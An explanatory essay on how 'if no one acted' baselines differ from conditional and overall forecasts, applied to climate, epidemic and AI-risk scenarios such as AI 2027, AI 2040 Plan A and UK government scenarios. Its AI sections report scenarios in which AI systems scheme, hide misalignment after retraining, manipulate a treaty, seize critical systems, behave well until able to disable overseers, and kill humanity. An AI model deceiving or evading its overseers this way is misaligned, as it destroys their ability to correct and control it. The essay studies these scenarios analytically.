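# "If no one acted" baselines in AI risk scenarios, and whether audiences understand them

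## What is a no-action baseline, and what is it meant to show?

A no-action baseline is a scenario or an estimate of what would happen if certain people or institutions took no new steps against a danger. Epidemiologists use such baselines to estimate how far a disease would spread without a vaccine, and climate researchers use them to estimate how far emissions would rise without further policy. Writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) use them to describe what could follow if governments, companies or the public did nothing to make AI safer. In each field, the baseline is a conditional claim that harm would follow, or would follow with some probability, if no one acted. It is not a prediction that no one will act, so it can be sound even if people do act and the harm never comes.

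Suppose a crippling AI-run attack on a power grid has a 40% chance of happening within ten years if no one acts to prevent it, and a 10% chance if people do. Suppose also that people are 70% likely to act.

### Scenarios, conditional forecasts and overall forecasts

A scenario describes a course of events under stated assumptions, with or without a probability. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, gives a similar definition in its glossary, *Annex I* (2022). It defines a scenario as a plausible description of how the future may develop, given a coherent set of assumptions about such things as prices and the rate of technological change. The glossary adds that scenarios are neither predictions nor forecasts.

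A conditional forecast is an estimate of what happens if a stated condition holds. The 40% and the 10% are both conditional forecasts. An overall forecast is an estimate of what will happen, allowing for how likely people are to act. Runge, Shea and colleagues (2024), in *Scenario design for infectious disease projections*, make nearly the same distinction for epidemics. They point out that forecasters also make assumptions, for instance about public behaviour or health policy, but include their uncertainty about those assumptions in the forecast. Scenario modellers choose the few conditions that interest them and work out the consequences of each separately, usually without estimating how likely the conditions are.

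It is possible to get from the one to the other. According to Runge and colleagues, a weighted combination of scenarios makes a proper forecast if the scenarios between them cover the important uncertainties and each has a likelihood attached. In the example there are only two cases, action and no action, so the sum is short:

overall forecast = 0.3 × 40% + 0.7 × 10% = 12% + 7% = 19%

(The sum takes for granted that people are as likely to act when the danger is great as when it is slight. More on that below.)

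Both risk figures, 40% and 19%, are correct, but they suit different purposes. A minister who can decide whether anything happens should compare the 40% with the 10%, because the likelihood of action is up to her. An insurer who has no say and wants to know how much money to set aside should use the 19%. Runge and colleagues describe the same distinction in public health, where a vaccination recommendation is a decision for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention but an uncertainty for a hospital that has to plan around it. Whether something counts as a decision or an uncertainty can also change over time. The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, which gathers projections from several modelling teams, built its first four rounds of scenarios around vaccination and measures such as distancing. Looking back, Runge and colleagues classed these as decisions in those rounds but as uncertainties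 in the fifth, in May 2021, when health agencies seemed to have resigned themselves to whatever individuals would choose.

The overall forecast can also change while the underlying danger stays the same. If action becomes 80% likely instead of 70%, the forecast drops from 19% to 16%, even though the chance of harm if no one acts is unchanged. A falling forecast may mean that the technology has turned out safer, or only that people now seem more likely to act.

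Action lowers the risk by 30 points, from 40% to 10%. Someone who starts from the overall forecast of 19% instead will find a gain of only 9 points, and may conclude that acting is hardly worth the effort. Those 9 points are how much the risk would fall if action, which is already likely, became certain. The forecast is already 21 points below 40% because the forecaster assumes people will probably act.

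### Worst cases, current policy and business as usual

A worst case is an outcome near the bad end of the range, whether or not people act. In the example, inaction most likely leads to no harm (a 60% chance), and the harm may occur even if people act (a 10% chance). A no-action baseline therefore has its own range of outcomes, and so does the action scenario beside it. In practice, people do confuse the two labels. *Mathematical modelling for pandemic preparedness in Canada* (Ogden, Acheson and colleagues, 2024) describes an early COVID-19 "worst-case scenario" that did not happen because public health measures prevented it. If the measures did prevent it, the scenario described inaction at least as much as bad luck.

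A current-policy baseline keeps the measures already adopted and adds no new ones. The phrase "no action" leaves unclear whether those measures stay in place. Suppose the 40% describes a world without any safeguards, and rules already in force lower the risk to 30%. New steps that lower it to 10% reduce the risk by 20 percentage points from current policy. An advocate who credits the new steps with the full 30-point drop from 40% is also counting the effect of the existing rules.

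Climate researchers have long faced this ambiguity. In the IPCC glossary, a reference scenario, the starting point for a comparison, can assume either no climate policies or specified ones, such as those in place or planned at the time. An older IPCC definition says baseline scenarios include all policies already in force, legislated or planned, but also gives "no policy scenario" as a synonym, so a reader who saw only that name would wrongly think the scenario included no policies.

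The IPCC glossary defines "business as usual" as assuming both that policies stay as they are and that social and economic development follows recent trends. The second assumption can fail while the first holds, for instance if AI systems suddenly improve much faster under unchanged laws. The phrase also sounds like a description of what to expect, which a no-action baseline need not be. The IPCC notes that researchers now use it less than they did. According to the IPCC's data centre, a projection becomes a forecast or prediction once someone calls it "most likely".

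### What the comparison is for

People use no-action baselines to measure what an action would achieve, to test policies against a common background, and to warn.

For measurement, the baseline works like the untreated group in a medical trial. The Scenario Modeling Hub's first round, in December 2020, included a scenario with no COVID-19 vaccination alongside others with various levels of coverage. Regulators had already approved a vaccine and manufacturers were making it, so nobody expected the no-vaccination scenario to happen. Runge and colleagues explain that the modellers kept it because the benefit of vaccination is the difference between that scenario and the others. The likelihood of inaction doesn't affect this measurement, but the scenarios must differ only in the action. Runge and colleagues recommend pairing simulation runs where possible, so that each run without the measure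 is matched to a run with it that has the same starting conditions and randomly drawn values. If an AI baseline also assumed faster technical progress than the action scenario, some of the 30 points would be due to the speed of progress, and readers could not tell how many.

People testing different policies need a background they can share. If the background already contained a licensing law, an official could not use it to find out what licensing would do, because adding the law again would change nothing. This is why the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), written for UK policymakers, leaves out any intervention by the UK government. A good test also varies the background. Runge and colleagues give the example of a disease-control measure that planners could apply nowhere, in one of three candidate places, or everywhere, with each option run under two assumptions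 about how contagious the disease is. That makes six scenarios, two of which are no-action baselines. If the same option is best under both assumptions, the planners can choose it without waiting to learn how contagious the disease is.

As a warning, a baseline gives people a reason to act while they still can. Imperial College London's Report 9 did this for COVID-19 in March 2020, and the UK's earlier *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* deliberately left out largely benign futures while stating that the risks it described were not inevitable. A warning that works can look like a mistake afterwards. A forecast that leads people to prevent what it describes is usually called self-defeating. In the example, though, only the overall forecast of 19% can be self-defeating. If publishing it alarms everyone into acting, the risk becomes 10%. The 40% doesn't change, because it is the risk if no one acts.

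A baseline can work as a warning only if inaction is a real possibility, as it is in the example, at 30%. Measurement doesn't require this. The no-vaccination scenario of December 2020 worked well for measurement, but it would have been odd to fear it when the vaccine was already on its way.

### Supposing inaction and learning of it

After the ten years, someone who has been out of touch might learn only that no one acted. Her estimate of the chance that the harm happened shouldn't automatically be 40%. People may have done nothing because the danger looked small, in which case their inaction is evidence about the danger.

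Suppose the danger in the example is equally likely to be serious or slight. If no one acts, a serious danger leads to harm 70% of the time and a slight one 10% of the time, which averages to the baseline's 40%. If people act, the chance of harm is 10% either way. People can partly tell which kind of danger they face, so they act 90% of the time when it is serious and 50% of the time when it is slight, which averages to the original 70% chance that they act.

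Among 1,000 such worlds, the danger is serious in 500. No one acts in 50 of these, and harm follows in 35. In the other 500, the danger is slight. No one acts in 250 of these, and harm follows in 25. Harm therefore follows in 60 of the 300 worlds where no one acts, or 20%. The baseline assumes that no one acts in any of the 1,000 worlds, including those where people would have acted. Harm then follows in 350 of the serious worlds and 50 of the slight ones, for a total of 400, or 40%. The 20% figure is lower because the danger was slight in most of the worlds where no one acted.

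Statisticians have a notation for each operation. *Conditioning* means restricting attention to the cases in which something was so:

P(harm | action = none) = P(harm and no action) / P(no action) = 6% / 30% = 20%

In plain words, this is the probability of harm, given that no one acted. The definition is the standard one, as in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018). *Intervention* means setting something by force, whatever would normally have decided it:

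P(harm | do(action = none)) = 40%

This is the probability of harm if action were set to none. The "do" comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. *Directed Information* (2026) explains it as replacing the mechanism that normally produces a variable with a fixed value, which cuts the variable off from its causes and leaves every other mechanism unchanged. One expression can combine both operations. If experts have *learned* that the danger is serious and are *supposing* that no one acts, the relevant figure is P(harm | danger = serious, do(action = none)), which is 70%.

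The table compares the first version of the example, in which action did not affect the size of the danger, with the second.

| Quantity | Action unrelated to the danger | Action likelier when the danger is serious |
|---|---|---|
| Harm if action were set to none (the baseline) | 40% | 40% |
| Harm, given the news that no one acted | 40% | 20% |
| Harm if people act | 10% | 10% |
| Overall forecast | 19% | 13% |

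The overall forecast falls to 13% (0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 10%) because people now tend to act where it matters. Someone who compared only the worlds where people acted with those where they did not would estimate the effect of action at 10 points, when it is actually 30.

In other cases the error is in the opposite direction. A government may do nothing because it is too weak or divided to act, and such a government would also cope badly with an attack. An estimate that took the news of its inaction into account would then be higher than the baseline.

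A sceptic may reply to a baseline, "but if no one acted, that would be because there was nothing to worry about." Philosophers call this backtracking, which means reasoning from a supposition back to what must have caused it. A no-action baseline should instead be read by following the supposition forward to its effects and leaving its causes as they were. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this kind of reasoning with a gas grill. The knob is set to high, but someone sets the flame to low by other means. The meat comes out rare, and the knob is still at high. The sceptic may well be right about what real inaction would reveal, but that is an answer to the 20% question.

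Some conditional forecasts unintentionally answer the 20% question. *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, an essay on the proposal to use betting markets to make decisions, considers two markets in Tesla's share price, one that counts only if the company fires Elon Musk and one that counts only if he stays. It objects that such markets show probabilistic relationships, not causal ones. A board might fire its chief executive because the company was already in trouble, and bettors would allow for that. The same problem arises with a forecasting question such as "If no major AI law passes by 2030, how likely is a disaster?" Forecasters who answer it well will consider why no law passed, so their sound conditional forecast may be a poor no-action baseline.

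The everyday phrase "if we do nothing" can mislead because "we" may mean the speaker's own group or everybody. *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning* gives every intervention an "idle" setting, which lets a variable take its course instead of setting it to a value. If only the speaker's group stays idle and everyone else does what they would have done anyway, the risk is close to the overall forecast. If "we" means everybody, action is set to none and the risk is 40%.

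### Baselines stated in advance and baselines reconstructed afterwards

The baselines described so far concern the future, so their creators do not yet know whether anyone will act and have to guess at much else. Researchers also build baselines for the past. The IPCC glossary mentions "counterfactual historical scenarios", in which researchers simulate the past without greenhouse gas emissions from human activity to find out how much of the observed climate change those emissions caused. Epidemiologists do something similar when they estimate how many people would have died in a past epidemic without the vaccine.

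The two kinds of baseline can give different numbers even if no one has made a mistake. In the second version of the example, an analyst who did not know how serious the danger was could properly say 40%. An analyst looking back should say 70% if later evidence shows that the danger was serious, and 10% if it shows that the danger was slight. She knows more, but she still cannot observe the world in which no one acted, so she has to estimate the effect of people's actions before she can subtract it. Runge and colleagues warn that the effect of a particular public health measure may remain unmeasurable even after the projection period has passed. The analyst looking back also knows the outcome and can choose assumptions to fit it, whereas a dated baseline with written assumptions was fixed before anyone knew the outcome.

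## Which AI risk scenarios assume that no one acts?

Very few AI risk scenarios assume that no one acts. In the scenarios of 2025 and 2026, many governments, companies and protesters try to do something about AI, and they sometimes succeed. Scenarios that leave out action leave out what one or two governments would do, or one kind of step, while other efforts continue. Some well-known probability estimates are even further from a no-action baseline, because the forecasters had already allowed for people's efforts when they chose a number.

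### A baseline with one government left out

The closest thing to a no-action baseline is the UK Government Office for Science's set of five scenarios for 2030, which leave out any intervention by the UK government but include action by others. In Augmented Growth, allied countries agree on safety standards that keep most AI systems secure, although compliance remains hard to confirm. In Slow Burn, governments use trade controls to limit access to the inputs that AI needs, organisations restrict what AI systems may do on their own, and populist parties campaign against the technology. In Take-Off, the most dangerous of the five, the United States and China race each other, safety gets a low priority, and AI systems that picked up hidden goals in training gain significant control over critical systems.

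The condition is therefore that the British government does not act. What everyone else does depends on the scenario. The office scores each scenario from 1 to 5 on six uncertainties, such as how capable AI becomes, how secure it is and how far states cooperate. Cooperation between states is a background condition that varies, like the contagiousness of the disease in the example from Runge and colleagues. An official can ask whether a British licensing law would work if allies agreed on standards, and whether it would work if the great powers were racing.

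The five scenarios are less useful for finding out what cooperation achieves. AI systems are much safer in Augmented Growth than in Take-Off, but they are also less capable, so a reader cannot tell how much of the difference in safety is due to the safety standards. Slow Burn and Open Frontier are easier to compare because AI capability scores 1 in both, while security scores 4 in Slow Burn and only 2 in Open Frontier. But powerful models are also far more widely available in Open Frontier, which helps criminals and hostile states, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of cooperation either.

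The five baselines have no action scenario to compare them with, so departments have to imagine a policy at work in each one. The office encourages this, but a minister can't tell from the scenarios alone how much a policy would lower any risk.

The five scenarios also come without estimates of how likely each one is. The office excludes these estimates because it holds that collecting data or calculating probabilities cannot resolve this kind of uncertainty. It also expects the real future to contain elements of every scenario, and perhaps to pass from one into another. A simple weighted sum of the five therefore can't produce an overall forecast, because it requires cases that don't overlap.

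It is somewhat unclear what the baseline excludes. If Britain is one of the allies that agree on standards in Augmented Growth, then its government has acted. Legal liability holds back the use of AI in Slow Burn, so existing law evidently stays in force. For Britain, the scenarios are therefore closer to a current-policy baseline than to one without rules. The office's wording is also inconsistent. One of its key findings is that AI could cause serious and possibly existential harm "without government intervention", and in a passage on the scenarios' limits it puts "government interventions" in general out of scope. Anyone who read only those lines would think that no government acts, but foreign governments intervene in at least two of the five scenarios.

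### Does the race ending of *AI 2027* describe inaction?

*AI 2027*, published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, is a month-by-month story about a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems take over more and more of its research. The project is a forecasting group around Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. Its members called the story their best guess and said their goal was "predictive accuracy".

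By September 2027 in the story, a system called Agent-4 is better at AI research than any human. It is also misaligned, meaning its goals differ from those its developers intended. OpenBrain's safety team finds worrying but inconclusive signs of this, and a committee of company and government representatives has to decide whether to keep using the system. The story then splits into two endings. In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue, and in mid-2030 an AI system kills humanity with biological weapons. In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down and reassess, and OpenBrain later shuts Agent-4 down.

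People in the race ending take many new steps against the danger, so it is not a no-action baseline, though it is easy to mistake it for one and to read the slowdown as the action scenario. Before the vote, the White House adds military and intelligence staff to OpenBrain's security team, tightens its restrictions on chip exports and has OpenBrain's employees wiretapped, which exposes the last Chinese spy. Officials and the company agree to have an emergency shutdown system for data centres. Thousands of copies of an older AI system check Agent-4's code. A whistleblower gives the safety team's memo to the *New York Times*, Congress issues subpoenas, European leaders hold summits to demand a pause, and the government sets up the committee that will take the vote.

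In *AI 2027*'s race ending, people keep acting after the vote. OpenBrain changes the written rules for its AI and retrains it slightly, which removes the warning signs but not the problem. China is behind in the race and its leader has come to fear misalignment, so he offers unprecedented concessions in return for a treaty to pause. Most Americans want to negotiate, but their president refuses. In 2029 the two countries agree that each will replace its AI with a jointly designed successor under international monitoring, but the AI systems on both sides have arranged the deal to serve their own interests.

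The characters in the race ending of AI 2027 do act, so it is not strictly a no-action baseline. But they act late, and much of what they do is meant to stop Chinese spies and competitors, not a disobedient AI. The safety team does catch Agent-4 scheming, though the AI Futures Project says in a footnote that it is very plausible no one would in reality.

The writers did not hold anyone's behaviour fixed, either. They ran about 25 tabletop exercises, took comments from more than 100 people, and tried to work out what governments and companies would do at each stage. A no-action baseline doesn't require that guess for the actors it names, because it assumes they do not act.

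"No one acts" could defensibly be read more loosely, to mean only that the committee doesn't halt the use of Agent-4 and everyone otherwise behaves as the writers expect. The race ending describes what follows in that case. It would work as a baseline for a committee member, much as the Government Office for Science's scenarios do for a British minister.

But the slowdown ending would still not show how much the step achieves. Both endings start from the same situation, as a fair comparison requires, but the AI Futures Project produced them by different methods. It wrote the race ending first, following what seemed most plausible. For the slowdown ending, it chose an outcome in which humans remain in control, then looked for what would be most likely to lead there. This is like a medical trial that compares a typical untreated patient with a treated patient picked for having recovered. The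 two endings show one way in which a slowdown could leave humans in control, but not how often it would. The group could equally have written a third ending in which the committee votes to slow down and the AI wins anyway.

*Thoughts on AI 2027*, a response from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, praises the scenario but calls the race ending its only realistic path and says the slowdown ending contains "wildly optimistic miracles". On that view, a vote to slow down so late would achieve far less than the contrast between the endings suggests.

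*AI 2027* presents slowing down as a better choice than racing, but it does not recommend its slowdown ending as a roadmap. In their introduction to a 2026 interview with Kokotajlo, Rodriguez and Cox summarize the scenario as ending in either human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. Extinction happens in the race ending, so the concentration of power refers to the slowdown ending.

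The main text gives no probability for either ending, and its uncertainty estimates are about speed. In the story, AI goes from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing all humans at every task within 2027, and the writers thought this could plausibly happen up to about five times faster or slower. In November 2025 they added a note saying that 2027 had been their single most likely year for human-level AI when they published, and that their median estimates were somewhat later.

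The most plausible path through a long story can still be improbable. If a story has ten turning points and its writers have an 80% chance of being right about each, independently of the others, the whole story has about an 11% chance of coming true. The race ending was written to allow for what people would do, but it describes one detailed path. It is not an overall forecast of catastrophe, which would have to include all the other paths that end as badly.

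### Plan A and the year 2030

In July 2026 the same group, the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario it describes as "a recommendation, not a prediction". In the scenario, the United States and China make a deal to control the development of AI, and superintelligence (AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task) arrives in 2040. The group writes that superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without decisive action by the two governments.

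That one remark is the announcement's whole baseline. It excludes decisive steps by two named governments, but not weaker measures or steps by companies and other countries. It also gives a date for the arrival of superintelligence rather than the probability of a disaster, so readers need a separate argument that superintelligence in 2030 would be dangerous.

*Introducing Plan A* (2026), an unofficial essay by someone who co-wrote *AI 2027* and wrote part of the Plan A scenario, explains the new scenario's assumptions. The story starts on a path like that of *AI 2027*, with the world heading for a badly controlled explosion in AI capability. From then on, America makes only good choices, by the writers' stipulation. Other countries act as the writers would expect them to in reality, and try to thwart America when they have a reason to.

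This is an intervention in the sense of Pearl's "do", because the scenario sets American policy and follows the effects forward. It predicts, rather than assumes, that China would agree to the deal, since China would share America's worries about the speed of change and, as it would be losing the race, an enforced tie would suit it. The race ending of *AI 2027* made a similar guess about China, but there China offered a pause and the United States refused, so the main political difference between the two stories is in American policy.

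The deal in Plan A relies on inspection rather than trust. Both countries take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, trace the existing ones, and move them to data centres that the other side can inspect. The group estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips. It then assumes that China hides the other 1.5% and uses them to build the most dangerous military AI it can, and calculates that this would take more than a decade. The action scenario therefore allows for cheating, as a serious conditional forecast should. Other parts are less rigorous, such as the middle of the scenario, in which AI systems as able as the best human minds cure diseases and make everyone rich. The essay describes this as the group's "pleasant fantasy".

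The ten-year gap between superintelligence in 2030 without the deal and in 2040 with it results partly from how the writers chose to end their story, not only from the deal. *Introducing Plan A* says that, "just for narrative flow", the final leap to superintelligence comes in 2040, soon after people have given AI systems control of such things as nuclear weapons. The essayist would accept a wait until 2100 if the AI systems of that time advised it.

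The error is larger if a reader takes the baseline from the wrong document. In *AI 2027*, superintelligence arrives in December 2027. A reader who subtracts that year from 2040 will credit the deal with a thirteen-year delay, but three of those years come from the later date the group uses in its new baseline, not from anything the two governments do.

The AI Futures Project's August 2026 timelines rest on a different condition, that AI progress is as fast as is technically feasible. This condition rules out deliberate slowing by anyone, including companies, but allows measures that make AI safer without delaying it, so it does not assume that no one acts. If governments or companies do slow progress and AI then arrives later than the timelines indicate, the delay will not show that the timelines were wrong.

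### "There is no business-as-usual scenario"

*The future of AI*, by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, states that "there is no business-as-usual scenario", meaning that a future without disruption is unlikely. The centre argues that existing AI is already capable enough to transform society, and that wide use of today's systems could change the nature of work and reshape cultural institutions. This is a claim about technology and society, and it does not rule out no-action baselines.

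The IPCC's definition of business as usual assumes both that life will go on much as before and that policy will not change. The centre rejects only the first assumption. Governments could still do nothing while AI changed the world around them, and a scenario in which they did nothing would be a good no-action baseline.

The centre did not write a baseline in which no one acts. Its five scenarios differ in whether AI comes to automate AI research and in whether one actor or many control the most advanced systems. Each has two endings. The scenarios are meant to let policymakers test their plans against very different futures, and the centre picked them partly for being varied and thought-provoking. The share of the ten endings that go badly is therefore not an estimate of how likely things are to go badly.

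In the scenario called Plateau, the stated assumptions are about technology and money. High-quality data runs out, AI agents remain unreliable, businesses adopt AI slowly and investors lose interest. The centre doesn't hold policy fixed, and a policy decision isn't what separates the two endings. A leading company gambles on one enormous training run. In the good ending the run yields only modest gains, the share prices of AI companies collapse, and people have time to get used to AI as "just another tool in society's toolkit". (This is fairly close to business as usual, whatever the centre's general claim.)

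In the bad ending, the gamble succeeds. A rival then releases a comparable model for anyone to download, and a research collective bypasses its safeguards. Civil society groups had called for regulation, but governments valued open models and saw little reason to restrict them. After a wave of automated hacking, the United States, the EU and China ban the open publication of models trained above a certain scale, but the copies already in circulation can't be recalled.

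An earlier ban might have prevented the bad ending, so a reader who blamed it on inaction would be partly right. But the good ending has no such ban either. The two endings differ mostly because of luck with a training run, so comparing them can't show what policy would achieve. In *AI 2027*, by contrast, the branches divide at a human decision.

In Big AI, another of the centre's scenarios, action against one danger contributes to another. Crises over deepfakes push the United States towards restricting open models, investors demand closed systems, and a few firms consolidate their control. In one ending, not even governments can challenge them. A baseline that assumed no action against deepfakes would leave out the restriction on open models, and might show less concentration of power than the scenario does. It therefore matters which danger the missing action would have addressed, as well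 as who fails to act.

### Probability estimates that already allow for action

Forecasters who give only a probability of catastrophe usually reveal even less about what they assumed people would do. The philosopher Toby Ord is an exception. In *The Precipice* (2020), he put the chance of an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential, at about one in six within a hundred years. He put the chance of such a catastrophe being caused by AI that does not share human values at one in ten.

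Both are overall forecasts. Ord explained that many estimates of future risk assume business as usual, meaning that concern about the dangers and spending to address them stay at their present level. His own figures would have been substantially higher on that assumption. He rejected it because he expected people to respond as the dangers grew, and he thought the higher figures would overstate the chance of a catastrophe. He suggested that the world was heading for a game of Russian roulette with two bullets in the gun, but that people would probably remove one in time.

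Taken literally, the image of two bullets in six chambers puts the risk under business as usual at one in three, about twice Ord's overall forecast. His version of business as usual includes the efforts people were already making, so it is also a current-policy baseline. A world with no efforts at all would presumably be even more dangerous.

The two bullets stand for all the dangers together, including engineered pandemics and nuclear war, so the image doesn't give a figure for AI alone. It would be a mistake to double Ord's one in ten and present one in five as his estimate for AI if no one does more, because that assumes he expected people to reduce the risk from AI in the same proportion as the total.

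Forecasts can also fall because forecasters come to expect more action. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 22 people in April and May 2023 for *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, half worried about AI and half sceptical. Most of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting events. For eight weeks the participants read, argued and estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The question included no condition about policy, so their estimates allowed for whatever action they expected.

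The worried group's median fell from 25% to 20%. Six of its eleven members lowered their estimates, and three of those six said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. These three may not have thought the technology itself was any safer.

In the power grid example, too, the overall forecast fell when action became more likely, even though the risk without action stayed at 40%. The study does not show that the whole group reasoned like this, because only three people gave this explanation and a median can move for several reasons at once.

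Even so, the fall from 25% to 20% is a poor reason to pay less attention to AI risk, because three of those who lowered their estimates thought that attention had reduced the risk.

Expectations about action also help explain why the two groups disagreed so widely. At the end of the project, the sceptics' median was 0.12% and the worried group's was 20%. Rosenberg and colleagues list four main sources of this disagreement, including how adequately each group expects society to respond to the dangers of advanced AI. In principle, two people could agree on the no-action baseline and still give very different overall forecasts.

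This probably does not explain most of the gap. Suppose both groups put the risk at 30% if society responds badly and at zero if it responds well. A forecast of 20% then implies a one-in-three chance of a good response, while a forecast of 0.12% implies a 99.6% chance, so the sceptics would have to be nearly certain that society will cope. It is more plausible that they also see less danger to begin with, which fits the other three sources of disagreement: how soon AI will far surpass humans, how often it will develop goals that could lead to human extinction, and whether killing everyone would remain difficult even for an advanced AI.

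The participants also made conditional forecasts, but these mostly served to find out what news would change their minds. One of the most informative questions was whether independent evaluators would find by 2030 that AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. A forecaster who imagines hearing such news should allow for the alarm it would cause and the measures that might follow, so her answer isn't an estimate of what would happen if no one took those measures.

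### Whose action each source leaves out

In the table, "nobody's" means that the writers or forecasters tried to allow for whatever people would do.

| Source | Action left out | Action still included | Probability or date | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government Office for Science, five scenarios for 2030 | New steps by the UK government | Steps by other states, companies and the public, varying by scenario | No likelihoods | Testing UK policy |
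| AI Futures Project, *AI 2027*, race ending | Nobody's, though the committee decides against halting Agent-4 | Security measures, export limits, monitoring, a failed US–China deal | No figure in the main text; the path that seemed most plausible | Accurate prediction |
| AI Futures Project, *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | Nobody's | A slowdown, and further steps chosen because they lead to human control | No figure in the main text | Depicting a more hopeful ending |
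| AI Futures Project, *AI 2040*, the path without a deal | Decisive steps by the US and Chinese governments | Weaker steps, and steps by others | Superintelligence in 2030 | Contrast with a recommended plan |
| AI Futures Project, timelines of August 2026 | Deliberate slowing by anyone | Safety measures that cause no delay | Dates for AI capabilities | Forecasting AI progress |
| Centre for Future Generations, five scenarios | Nobody's | Steps by governments and companies, some too late and some with harmful side effects | Futures without disruption "unlikely" | Testing policy |
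| Ord, overall forecast | Nobody's | The response he expects as dangers grow | 1 in 6 for all dangers, 1 in 10 for AI | Best estimate of the actual risk |
| Ord, business as usual | Any increase in concern or spending | Efforts at their present level | About 1 in 3 for all dangers, if the roulette image is exact | Contrast with his overall forecast |
| Rosenberg and colleagues, final medians | Nobody's | Whatever each participant expects | 20% (worried group), 0.12% (sceptics) | Finding out why informed people disagree |

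## Whose inaction is assumed, and is such a world plausible?

"If no one acts" can describe several different worlds, and the estimated harm depends on which one the writer has in mind. A baseline should therefore specify five things:

1. Which actors take no new steps: one government, all governments, companies, the public or everyone.
2. Which measures count as action. A company may make its AI more reliable just to please customers, with no thought of preventing a disaster.
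3. Whether rules already in force stay in force.
4. Whether people change their behaviour without being told to.
5. The date from which no one takes new steps.

The second item can be very exact. When the Centre for Future Generations built its AI scenarios, it counted an international safety agreement only if the agreement was binding, covered at least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, the EU and China, and restricted the development of AI models above a certain threshold. A voluntary pledge or a treaty without China would not count.

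Suppose criminals use AI to imitate the voices of people's relatives and ask for money over the phone. An analyst wants to know how many of these frauds will succeed in one country in 2030 if no one acts. If there are no rules or precautions and the public is as trusting as it is today, the answer is 1,000,000.

Four things could lower that number. A law in force since 2025 makes banks hold large transfers for a day, which stops a fifth of the frauds. AI companies plan to add checks to their voice software, which would stop a quarter of the rest. Phone companies are installing filters against sales calls, which also stop a sixth of the frauds that remain. People who hear of friends losing money start to ring back before paying, which stops a fifth of those still left.

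| What still happens in the baseline | Successful frauds in 2030 |
|---|---|
| None of the four | 1,000,000 |
| The bank law | 800,000 |
| The bank law and the AI companies' checks | 600,000 |
| The bank law, the checks and the phone filters | 500,000 |
| All of these, and the public's growing caution | 400,000 |

An analyst could label any of these rows "if no one acts". The phone companies aren't trying to prevent fraud, so whether their filters belong in the baseline depends on whether an action must have that purpose to count. A baseline that includes only the rules that existed in January 2024 would exclude the bank law, and the last figure would rise from 400,000 to 500,000.

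Now suppose the government is considering a licensing law for voice software that would halve the number of frauds, whatever else happens. If all four of the other things happen anyway, the licensing law lowers the total from 400,000 to 200,000. A minister who compares that 200,000 with the 1,000,000 in the first row will think her law prevents 800,000 frauds, which is four times too many. She would be safer quoting the percentage, because the law halves the number in every row. (Even the percentage would vary if the licensing law and the companies' own checks stopped the same frauds.)

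### Would people really do nothing?

A critic may object that the world in the first row could not exist. Long before a million frauds a year succeeded, newspapers would report the problem, banks would worry about refunds and families would agree on passwords. On this view, a baseline that includes all of the harm without any response is incoherent, because visible harm provokes a response.

A similar objection applies to baselines that leave out the damage the harm itself would do. *The appropriate use of reference scenarios in mitigation analysis* (Grant, Hawkes and colleagues, 2020) examines the scenarios climate modellers use as a comparison when studying ways to cut emissions. Many of these scenarios leave out the economic effects of warming. In one, SSP5-Baseline, growing demand for fossil fuels makes the world 5°C warmer by 2100, but the warming does not harm the economy.

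This omission makes inaction look better than it would be. The economy in the baseline is too rich, so cutting emissions seems to cost more than it does. An incoherent baseline can also make inaction look worse than it would be, as in the fraud example, which leaves out the public's reaction.

Modellers can have a practical reason to leave climate damage out of their scenarios. *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7* (Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) sets out the scenarios that climate models will run for the IPCC's next assessment. Other researchers will then use the results to estimate the damage, and might count it twice if the scenarios already included it. Van Vuuren and colleagues acknowledge that their scenarios are plausible only on the assumption that climate change has no impacts, and that this matters most for the scenarios with the most warming.

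The usual reply to the critic is that a baseline used for measurement need not be likely, as with the COVID-19 scenario in which nobody was vaccinated. Grant and colleagues give a similar example from climate policy. The UN's 2019 *Emissions Gap Report* compared existing policies with a world without them and found that the policies would cut emissions by only about 4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2030. The estimate was useful even though the world without climate policies no longer existed.

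An analyst can suppose without contradiction that people do nothing, just as one can suppose that someone sets a grill's flame to low while its knob is at high. But the grill needs only one adjustment, while keeping a whole country passive through years of worsening fraud requires the analyst to override people's reactions again and again, which makes the country in the baseline less and less like a real one.

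The reply is right that total inaction is a suitable baseline for measuring everything a set of actions achieves. But the critic is right to object when someone presents it as the future to expect, or uses it to measure the effect of one action added to many others. The minister made the second mistake when she credited her law with preventing 800,000 frauds.

Whether inaction is plausible also depends on how visible the harm is. Fraud builds up in public, so a baseline that runs for many years should either include people's response or explain why there isn't one. But an AI system might behave well until it could disable its overseers. Those overseers would have nothing to respond to before then, so their inaction is much more plausible.

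### RCP8.5 and "business as usual"

Climate researchers have argued about these questions for years, mainly because of RCP8.5, a pathway that assumes very high emissions and a dramatic expansion of coal use. It is one of the "representative concentration pathways", a set of possible futures for greenhouse gases that researchers developed as inputs for climate models. The 8.5 is the extra heating in 2100, in watts per square metre.

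Hausfather (2019) explained in *The high-emissions 'RCP8.5' global warming scenario* that a large share of recent climate impact studies had focused on RCP8.5. People often called this pathway "business as usual", which suggested that it was the likely result if society made no concerted effort to cut emissions.

Hausfather and Peters, in *Emissions*, a January 2020 comment in *Nature*, urged people to stop treating the worst case for warming as the most likely outcome. They argued that more realistic baselines would lead to better policy. The label "business as usual" had made it harder to tell a worst case from a no-action baseline.

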